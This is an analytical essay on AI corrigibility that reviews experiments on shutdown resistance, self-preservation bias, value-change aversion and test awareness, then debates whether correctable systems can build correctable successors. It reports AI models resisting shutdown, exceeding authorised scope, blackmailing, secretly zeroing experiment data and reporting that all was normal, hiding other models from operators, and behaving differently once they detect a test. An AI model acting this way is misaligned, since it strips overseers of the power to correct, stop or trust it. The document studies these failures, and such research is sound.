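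Explanations like these may not reveal the true cause, but the wording of the requests provides some independent evidence. One version stated that the requesting team had cancelled the task and would not use the model's changes. Models failed to comply with this version least often in all three sets of tests. In the real sessions, the rate was 0.3 percent, compared with 2.7 percent for a plain request to stop. Cancelling the task removes the reason to finish it. A model that resisted mainly to keep running would have just as much reason to resist, so the difference suggests that the models were mostly trying to complete their work.

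Doubt about who sent the request also matters. When Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check, Qwen's rate on the harder of the two benchmarks rose from 11.7 to 47.5 percent and Kimi's from 3.9 to 29.1 percent. In 77 percent of the failures without the check, the model carried on with the job without refusing or asking for a delay, so an operator who looked only for explicit refusals would have missed most of the failures.

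These tests miss models that talk their operators out of sending a request. They also cover only goals that the model receives in its instructions, so they do not show what a model would do to pursue a goal it had picked up in training, which is the case that worries MIRI's researchers most.

### Does resistance grow with capability?

A trend across increasingly capable models would be better evidence about later systems than the rate in any single model. According to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), Perez and colleagues found in 2023 that larger models expressed a stronger preference for keeping their goals, and that models with more training on human feedback expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown. Those models only answered questionnaires, but in Schlatter's experiment, where models had to act, the most capable ones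 also resisted shutdown most.

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues developed a more elaborate measure in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They repeatedly ask a model which of two outcomes it prefers, and use the answers to give each outcome a utility. Then they ask about futures in which one of those preferences has been reversed. If a model gives a fall in global poverty a utility of 5 and receiving a kayak a utility of 1, a future in which it preferred the kayak would be a reversal of severity 4. They calculate the correlation between the severity of a reversal and how much the model likes that future. A strongly negative correlation means the model most dislikes changes to the preferences it holds most strongly.

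The correlation became lower as models became larger, so larger models were more opposed to having their values changed. But part of this trend might come from how it was measured. *Utility Engineering* reports that the calculated utilities predict the choices of larger models better, which means small models answer less consistently. Inconsistent answers push any measured correlation towards zero, whatever the model's attitude. Suppose a small and a large model both have a true correlation of −0.6. If noise shrinks it by three-quarters in the small model and by a fifth in the large one, the measured correlations will be −0.15 and −0.48, and the large model will look much less corrigible.

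Mazeika and colleagues also acknowledge that disliking a change is different from resisting it. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated their method of measuring utilities on seven newer models. The utilities correctly predicted about 94 percent of the choices set aside for checking, so the preferences were consistent. Yet the paper reports a gap between these preferences and the models' behaviour. Its outcomes concerned religion, animals, countries and policy, so it does not test the finding about value change.

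At least one trait improved with model size. *Utility Engineering* found that larger models were more averse to outcomes that would give them coercive power, although a few capable models were exceptions.

Another measure shows no clear relation to capability. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models whether a company should replace an existing AI system with a slightly better one. Each model judged the same figures twice, once as the existing system and once as its replacement. The researchers counted how often a model recommended keeping the existing system in the first role but switching in the second.

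Most of the models were biased in more than 40 percent of the 1,000 scenarios, but the rate had little to do with how capable they were. Mistral-Nemo-Instruct scored 35 percent on a test of graduate-level science questions and a fast version of Grok 4 scored 86 percent, yet both were biased in about 77 percent of scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did nearly as well as Grok on the science test, was biased in only 3.5 percent. The rate also changed sharply between successive versions of the same product, rising from 20 percent for GPT-5.1 to 61 percent for GPT-5.2.

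Letting a model reason for longer usually reduced the bias. Qwen3-8B was biased in 86 percent of scenarios with its reasoning switched off and in 42 percent with it on. This counts against the idea that a model becomes more self-protective as it reasons for longer. But Migliarini and colleagues note that longer reasoning may also help a model detect what the researchers are testing.

A model might also argue for whichever system it has been told to be, without caring about its own survival. To check this, the researchers asked models to judge the same figures from an outsider's position. Models told they were the replacement generally gave the same answers as they did as outsiders, but the most biased models answered differently when told they were the existing system. So the models were not arguing equally for both roles, though this does not show what motivated them.

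Self-preservation may be too narrow a description. Fortune (2026) covered University of California research in which models acted to preserve other models. The researchers suggested that the models might be copying the human tendency to protect others. A model that hides another model from its operators hinders correction, whether or not it also tries to preserve itself.

These studies do not support the claim that resistance rises steadily with capability. The best evidence for such a rise comes from what models say they prefer, but their behaviour seems to depend at least as much on how each company trains them as on capability. GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6, later models from the companies whose systems resisted most in the maths test, complied with more than 99.5% of the signed requests in each *ShutdownMod* setting. *ShutdownMod* is a different test with clearer instructions, so this result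 does not establish that resistance has declined, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that greater capability alone makes models resist.

### Going beyond what people have authorised

Companies also find failures that have little to do with shutdown. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to the Reuters report *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

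Exceeding authorised scope and resisting shutdown can occur separately. An agent that repairs a database it was told to leave alone has exceeded its scope, but it may stop as soon as it is told to. The models that failed in *ShutdownMod* often kept to the job they had been given but continued it after the operator had withdrawn permission. OpenAI's decision is therefore evidence that a leading model could not be trusted to respect limits, but it does not show that the model would have resisted being switched off.

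The two failures are still connected. A system that ignores limits on what it may touch could interfere with its own monitoring because the monitoring slows its work, even if it isn't trying to preserve itself. Ignoring limits is the more basic problem for Firt's controller, since his design works only if the solver has no unapproved route to the outside world.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated cases in which an agent interfered with its principal's work when nobody was trying to shut it down. In one, an AI research assistant objected to an experiment, secretly replaced some of its data with zeros and reported that everything had gone normally. It admitted this only under direct questioning. This behaviour breaks the 2015 condition against deceiving the programmers. Other models often intervened without permission but told the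 team, which leaves people able to correct the system. Lynch and colleagues deliberately searched for failures, and they warn that the resulting failure rates should not be used to rank models.

### From an experiment to a forecast

Thorstad sets out the argument from these experiments to existential risk in three claims:

1. Some leading AI systems resist shutdown in some situations.
2. Without substantial intervention, some leading future systems will probably do so too.
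3. Without substantial intervention, some of them will probably resist even when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe.

He expects few people to dispute the first two claims, but thinks the evidence for the third is weak. He gives four reasons, all based on the maths experiment. The models' actions threatened no serious harm. The experiment was a single study of one task. Most of the resistance that persisted despite an instruction to comply came from Grok 4, which researchers already considered unusually risky, and the results from the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. Clearer instructions also stopped the resistance.

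The second reason is somewhat weaker now that studies of blackmail, software replacement and ordinary programming, though they measure different things, have all found some models that put something else ahead of correction. The third is less reassuring than it looks, because a catastrophe would need only one widely used system that resists. Without being told to comply, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 also resisted at least 88 percent of the time.

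The first and fourth reasons are harder to answer. A defender of the argument can say that nobody can safely run the experiment Thorstad wants, in which a real catastrophe is at stake. If models avoid shutdown to finish a few easy maths problems, they might try harder when the task matters more. Clear instructions help only with conflicts that people have foreseen, and a capable system in a new field will meet many others.

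This reply is a good argument for the second claim, that we should expect resistance to reappear in new situations unless developers work to prevent it. But a model that keeps working on maths problems has had no indication that continuing would hurt anyone. To conclude that a system would continue even when it knew that people would die, we must also assume that it cares too little about them to stop. No experiment of this kind has realistically tested that assumption.

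How much the results say about later systems depends on why the present ones resist, and the experiments suggest several causes that would develop differently:

| Possible cause | Evidence for it | What to expect from more capable systems |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear instructions | Clearer priorities ended resistance in the maths test | Less resistance, as systems get better at understanding what people mean |
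| A wish to finish the task | Models rarely resisted once the task had been cancelled | More resistance, if developers reward systems for completing long projects |
| Habits learned from human text | Anthropic's explanation of the blackmail | It depends on what later training adds or removes |
| A lasting aversion to shutdown or change | Blackmail without a conflict of goals, and stated preferences about value change | More dangerous resistance, because such systems could hide it and act on it more effectively |

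The evidence is best for the first two causes, and they have opposite implications for later models. Better understanding should remove the cases in which a model misjudges what its operators want, but it will not help when the model understands them and has learned that leaving work unfinished lowers its reward. Much therefore depends on whether developers who train systems on longer tasks also reward them for stopping.

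Present models can also achieve less by resisting than a superintelligence could. Most of the tested models could at most edit a script or send an email, and the testers could undo the result. A model that resists under those conditions has either misjudged its position or not thought about it. Even if developers trained away every such case, they would learn little about a system that complied because it had correctly judged that resistance would fail.

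### What a good result would show

When a model complies in every test, the obvious worry is that it recognised the tests. Suppose a model would resist 10 percent of genuine shutdown requests but always complies when it notices a test. If it notices 95 percent of tests, researchers will see it resist in

0.05 × 10 = 0.5

percent of them. If they make the tests realistic enough that it notices only half, they will see 5 percent. An apparent improvement from 5 to 0.5 percent could therefore mean that a new model is better at recognising tests and no safer in use.

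To gauge how serious this problem is, Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to estimate the probability that a transcript came from a test. The estimates averaged about 95 percent for one set of benchmark jobs and 98 percent for the other. For the real developers' sessions, the average was 43 percent before the stop request and 79 percent after it. Records of genuine use in a separate collection received 81 percent, so by this measure the modified sessions looked no more artificial than real work. However, the models under test may detect different clues from those the two judges used.

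A model that recognises a test can also behave worse than it would with a real operator, because it may treat the test as a game. In the maths experiment, the models' reasoning sometimes included the possibility that getting past the shutdown message was the real puzzle. In the simulations by Lynch and colleagues, the only model that often sabotaged work in secret also mentioned most often that it might be in a test. So researchers cannot assume that models will behave worse in real use than in tests.

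Training a model on situations similar to a test can also make the test a poor guide to how the model behaves elsewhere. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell close to zero after it was trained on artificial situations similar to the blackmail test. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models. A test result is more informative if the developer has neither trained on the test nor used it to choose between methods.

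Full compliance can indicate a fault. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest bias in the study by Migliarini and colleagues, but when they gave it real benchmark scores, it usually agreed to be replaced by almost any rival, including some with worse scores. That is safer than refusing, but a system that gives way to anyone can be switched off by people who have no right to do so. The *ShutdownMod* tests that combine genuine requests with planted ones are better here, because a model can't pass them by always giving the same answer.

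Tests also cannot rule out rare failures, even if the model is not deceptive. If a model complies in all of 1,000 independent tests, a researcher can be about 95 percent confident that its failure rate in similar situations is below 0.3 percent. A company whose agents receive 100,000 stop requests a year could still see as many as 300 failures. That may be tolerable for programming assistants, since an engineer can end the process in some other way, but not for a system that could prevent any second attempt to stop it.

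Researchers can make good results more informative by letting the model influence whether anyone sends the stop request, as Biyani and colleagues recommend, or by training a model to have a harmful goal and checking whether the test reveals it. If the test misses a goal they planted, another model's pass means little. They can also study whether good behaviour survives further training, which bears more directly on later systems than another test of a present model at one point in its training.

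In an early test, Anthropic gave several versions of a small model different amounts of alignment training, then trained each with reinforcement learning. The versions that started out better aligned stayed better aligned throughout. This is encouraging, but the reinforcement learning was also meant to make the models harmless. A harder test would reward the model for months of profitable work that a shutdown would interrupt, and then ask it to stop.

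## Can correctable systems be used to build correctable successors?

A company might be able to reach a correctable superintelligence in steps, by building a correctable system slightly more capable than present ones, using it to help build the next, and continuing from there. Leike's plan to automate alignment research and Carlsmith's case for systems of intermediate capability both depend on something like this. If it works, people who take the modest approach don't need a theory that covers every later system in advance.

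The risk at each step depends on which part of the work the AI does. A model that makes code run faster has little chance to pass on its flaws, while one that writes training examples about deference could pass on many.

### A model of inherited error

Let a system's error be the share of situations in which it would fail to accept or assist correction. Suppose the first system has an error of 0.1, and each generation multiplies the error by *k*. After *n* generations the error is

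0.1 × *k*ⁿ.

If *k* is 0.5, the error falls to about 0.003 after five generations. If *k* is 1.5, it rises to about 0.76, and the fifth successor fails in roughly three-quarters of situations.

Greater capability tends to raise *k*, because a more capable system meets new situations and has new options. Repairs by the developers and the system itself lower *k*. If added capability doubles the error and repairs then remove three-quarters of it, *k* is 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. If repairs remove only a quarter, *k* is 2 × 0.75 = 1.5.

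Real errors would not follow such a simple rule, and one bad generation could undo several good ones. Four generations that each halve the error, followed by one that multiplies it by 100, would leave an error of about 0.63. Soares's sharp left turn would be a jump of this kind.

### Why a roughly corrigible agent might repair itself

In a post also called *Corrigibility*, Christiano (2017) gave reasons to expect what amounts to a *k* below 1. He argued that most agents would prefer to build successors that share their own preferences. If developers gave such an agent a distorted version of what they wanted, it would pass the distortion on.

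A corrigible agent would instead want successors that share its overseer's preferences. It wouldn't need to know those preferences exactly, since even an agent with a rough idea of them can tell that its overseer would want it to understand them better. It would therefore have a reason to help correct its own mistakes. Christiano called this a "broad basin of attraction", meaning that systems that start anywhere within a wide range tend to move towards the same acceptable result.

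He had in mind an "act-based" agent, as he called it, which chooses each action according to what its overseer wants in the short term. In one version, the agent predicts how happy the overseer would be with each possible action and takes the one with the highest prediction. It turns off when the overseer presses the button because the overseer prefers that, so nobody has to balance the value of shutdown against the value of the task. Omohundro's argument that agents protect their goals mostly does not apply here, because the overseer also has preferences about whether the agent protects its goals.

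Christiano expected that if near-future systems can predict their overseers well enough to be corrigible, their superintelligent successors will too, because a smarter agent should predict its overseer better. An agent does not need a detailed model of human values to predict that people dislike being lied to, and he thought it was easier to recognise that a plan would mislead someone than to invent such a plan.

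But a smarter agent also searches through more plans. Suppose one plan in a million is manipulative but wrongly gets the highest score from the predictor. An agent that compares 100 plans has about a 0.01 percent chance of finding one, while an agent that compares 10 million almost certainly will. To lower this risk, better prediction has to reduce the rate of these mistakes faster than the number of plans grows.

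Christiano acknowledged that his argument mostly covered situations like those in training. He thought the most plausible remedy was adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that make a system fail and train it on them. He also warned that learned corrigibility does not protect well enough against such failures, because it can fail in the same way. He believed people could already write code that was reasonably likely to solve the problem, but could not know that it would.

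The agent must also care about its overseer's wishes directly. Christiano expected that if it cooperated only because its long-term goals were nearly the same as the overseer's, a slight difference between those goals would make the two adversaries.

### Corrigibility as the only goal

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, doubts that developers will get a corrigible agent by training it to satisfy people's preferences. Suppose the agent values happiness a little more than people would want on reflection. If it reveals this, its developers will correct it, and the future will be worse by the agent's standard. The agent therefore has a reason to hide the flaw, whereas Christiano's argument requires it to have a reason to reveal the flaw.

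In *0. CAST* (2024), the first post of a series, Harms proposes making corrigibility an agent's only top-level goal, an approach called "corrigibility as singular target" (CAST). The agent would aim to keep its principal informed and able to correct it, and would want anything else only as a means to this. Harms thinks it is a mistake to train a system to be both corrigible and ethical, as companies now tend to do, because a crude version of ethics might lead the system to resist correction, as most goals would.

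An agent with this goal could still do useful work, because it would treat instructions as a form of correction. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) gives the example of an agent whose principal tells it to draw cats. The pictures themselves don't directly affect the principal's power to correct the agent. But spoken commands are part of that power, so the agent would weaken it by ignoring even one.

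In a November 2025 debate with Jeremy Gillen, a former MIRI researcher, moderated by Liron Shapira, Harms explained why he expects near misses to be repairable. He compared a corrigible agent with "Sleepy Bot", an imaginary AI that wants only to switch itself off. A small mistake in building Sleepy Bot might produce an AI that wants never to be switched on again, and it might take over the world to make sure of that. By contrast, an AI that narrowly missed being corrigible might discover that a certain input would make it turn on people. As long as nobody had used that input, it would still want to help its principal, so it could report the problem and suggest a repair. Harms did not claim that this would happen after every mistake, and he expected the AI to kill everyone if developers missed by a lot.

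Utility indifference failed because the agent had no reason to make its successor accept shutdown. Harms expects a corrigible agent to pass corrigibility on, because the agent aims to keep the principal in control, and a successor that ignored the principal would take that control away.

His plan for reaching such an agent is slow. Developers would first train a model on examples of corrigible behaviour while people could still easily outthink it. They would then expose it to unfamiliar tasks in a closed laboratory, look for even the smallest failures and train it again. They would increase its intelligence only when they were very confident, and would pause or partly reverse the increase if something went wrong. Later the AI would help, for example by proposing tests for a copy of itself that did not know about them.

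Harms also recognizes that the plan could fail, because an agent learning to be effective also learns to protect itself from interference, and it may start to treat correction as interference.

### Flaws that nobody can see yet

Like Harms, Gillen would rather make an AI corrigible than try to give it human values, because corrigibility would let people correct other mistakes. But he objects to the plan of reaching corrigibility through repeated repairs. In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025), he compares this plan to building a new kind of cargo ship that has to survive an ocean storm after ten years of use, when the builder can test it only on a lake.

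Testing a boat on a lake reveals leaks and drag, which the builder can fix. But the lake never stresses the hull as much as an ocean storm would, so the builder has to estimate the largest waves, calculate how strong each part must be, and test the parts separately. Doing this requires a theory of how the lake differs from the ocean.

An AI might first face conditions far from those it was tested in after it has helped to run ten large research projects, improved itself with the engineers' approval, and thought hard about why it does what it does. Gillen says developers can do little more than guess how training affects behaviour in such conditions. When they see bad behaviour, the easiest response is to train against it until it disappears, but this may teach the system to pass the test without removing the cause.

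One of his examples is a person who behaves well by imagining what a mentor would say, but consults this imagined mentor only on subjects the mentor knows better. As the person learns more, such subjects run out and the mentor's influence ends. An AI that deferred to its overseers only on subjects they knew better would pass every test while it was weaker than them.

The error model can include flaws of this kind. Split the first system's error of 0.1 into 0.09 that tests reveal and 0.01 that they miss. Suppose repairs halve the visible part in each generation, while the hidden part grows by half:

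| Generation | Visible error | Hidden error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First system | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.100 |
| After 1 | 0.045 | 0.015 | 0.060 |
| After 3 | 0.011 | 0.034 | 0.045 |
| After 5 | 0.003 | 0.076 | 0.079 |
| After 10 | below 0.001 | 0.577 | 0.577 |

Developers would see their measured error fall in every generation. Total error would also fall at first, so the early success would be real. Gillen describes this as a feedback loop running out of fuel, because once the visible problems are gone, the developers have nothing left to learn from.

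Gillen thinks a corrigible AI trying to help people find the hidden part would be in much the same position as the researchers, guessing how it would change under conditions it had not yet met. A commenter asked why the AI could not notice and report a flaw as it emerged. Gillen agreed that it sometimes could, for example if its view of how much its overseer knows changed gradually, but he expects most such changes to be fast once the AI considers the right question. He agreed that losing religious faith, which often happens in stages, is a decent analogy.

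This exchange matters more to the dispute than the ship does. Developers can catch many flaws that their tests miss if a system usually goes through a period in which it has noticed a flaw and still wants its principal to know, but not if that period is very short.

Gillen concludes that the process is almost guaranteed to fail. He bases this partly on a list of flaws that could survive every available test, and he admits that making such a list could lead him to overestimate the risk. The number of possible flaws matters less if one motive leads the AI to repair most of them. Suppose there are 100 flaws and developers have a 99 percent chance of repairing each. If the repairs are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is about 37 percent. If every repair depends on whether the AI sincerely wants to help, the chance could be close to 99 percent. But in that case, a system that only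 appeared to want to help might leave every hidden flaw in place.

Harms now accepts much of Gillen's criticism. He has added a warning to *0. CAST* that the series contains serious flaws, including in the basin metaphor and in the hope of succeeding without a deeper theory. Making a nearly corrigible system fully corrigible might require a different architecture rather than the small change the metaphor suggests, and such a large change could take the system out of the basin.

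Harms's attempt to define corrigibility mathematically also failed. The AI was supposed to maximise a measure of its principal's power, which was one expected value minus another. Harms later realised that the AI could raise the measure by making the subtracted value extremely low. If the two values are 10 and 5, the measure is 5, but if the AI reduces the second to −1,000, the measure rises to 1,010. The subtracted value described the normal case, in which people act on the values they really have, so the AI would have had a reason to ruin the world in that case. Harms published the formula in June 2024 and the correction in November 2025, and as far as he could tell, no other researcher who read it had noticed the problem. People who check a design before an AI builds it could miss similar errors.

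He still thinks corrigibility is the best available target. But he said in the debate that even if Anthropic and Facebook adopted it, he would still expect things to go about as badly, because so many other problems would remain.

### Can people oversee a much smarter system?

Even if each generation remained willing to accept correction, someone would have to notice what needed correcting. Harms writes that safety under CAST comes from wise oversight, and that this might break down with a superintelligence. He compares the principal to a preschool child trying to check an adult's plans. The adult may sincerely want the child to be able to fix mistakes, but the child cannot follow the plans.

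A truly corrigible agent, in his view, would respond by slowing down, pointing out possible errors and explaining its plans until the principal had real control. That could make it too slow to be useful. In 2024 he estimated a chance of perhaps 25 percent that people would need such a system to work faster, or on more complex problems, than a team of wise operators could check. He put the chance higher if many groups had the technology. He also expects a corrigible AI to lose a war against a similar AI that does not have to consult anyone.

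One defender of CAST thinks Harms concedes too much. As a corrigible AI learns what its principal wants, the principal will need to give fewer instructions, until the AI is hard to distinguish from one that shares the principal's values. With the AI's help, the principal will also get better at overseeing it. People can benefit from advice without following all the reasoning behind it, as a driver does when an honest mechanic says that better wheel alignment will save fuel. The child would probably do no better at writing down its own values for an AI to follow. The defender therefore sees difficult oversight as a reason to slow down rather than to choose another goal.

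The comparison with other goals is persuasive, but a strategy can be better than its rivals and still have a *k* above 1. The driver can also measure the car's fuel use and consult a second mechanic, whereas perhaps nobody can independently check a superintelligence's advice. The defender suggests looking for evidence of honesty inside the AI, which would help if the methods kept up with the AI. The defender admits that decisions too urgent for the principal to consider remain a problem.

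A corrigible agent would also be unlikely to start acting on its principal's values without being asked. Harms describes an agent that Alice sends out for groceries. It has money left over, and it knows that she is sad and that ice cream usually cheers her up. An agent fully aligned with Alice's values would buy some, but a corrigible one would not, because she didn't ask for it. If later generations acted more and more on what they predicted Alice wanted, they would lose some of the caution that made their mistakes easy to correct.

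Better oversight would not help if the principal wanted something terrible. Harms expects a corrigible AI to build a biological weapon if its principal insisted after repeated warnings, so he says it must answer only to wise representatives. Potham and Harms suggest certifying and auditing principals, and setting technical limits on the system that hold regardless of what they command. Those limits would have to be outside the agent's goals, perhaps in something like Firt's controller, because otherwise the agent would have a second goal to protect, which CAST is meant to avoid.

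### How much evidence there is

Researchers have tested very little of this. Potham and Harms propose experiments but don't report results. They suggest training models with 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) solely for corrigibility, using several methods, and checking whether the trait survives further training in other abilities. In another test, the principal would tell a model how to treat its users and later give it a conflicting order, and the model should follow the new order.

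Potham and Harms also wrote short stories for teaching the concept to language models. They replaced "corrigible" with an unfamiliar word, "anapartistic", because models already associate corrigibility with ethics and with balancing the interests of several groups. In one story, a principal tells an agent to throw away all the food in a pantry, and the agent gives the unexpired cans to a food bank. They label this a failure because the agent has pursued something other than its principal's control. In the debate, Harms proposed asking many people what a corrigible agent would do in particular situations. If they mostly agreed, that would support his claim that corrigibility is a single simple concept, which training could plausibly aim at. Gillen has more trouble seeing a simple core in the concept.

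According to the summary of Robert Wiblin's interview with Harms, effectively nobody works full-time on corrigibility, and the field needs experiments. Harms also wrote in 2024 that he knew of no published demonstration that learning to be more capable pushes a system away from corrigibility.

Hudson's related experiments in *Corrigibility Transformation* tested a different goal, which left the language models free to cheat on their programming tests. A model that followed CAST should instead tell its principal that the tests were easy to exploit. Researchers could run the same tasks with a CAST prompt and count how often the model reported this, although this would show only that the model understood the goal.

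To estimate *k*, researchers would need to follow a flaw from one generation to the next. They could train a small model to be mostly corrigible, plant a flaw unknown to both the model and a separate team of developers, and have each generation write training data for the next. After five generations, they could measure whether the flaw had shrunk and whether the developers' own tests had detected it. Anthropic found that better-aligned small models stayed better aligned under further training, which is encouraging, but it kept training the same models and did not have them help build new ones. Even if *k* were well below 1 among small models, it might not stay there once models understood their own training better than the developers did.
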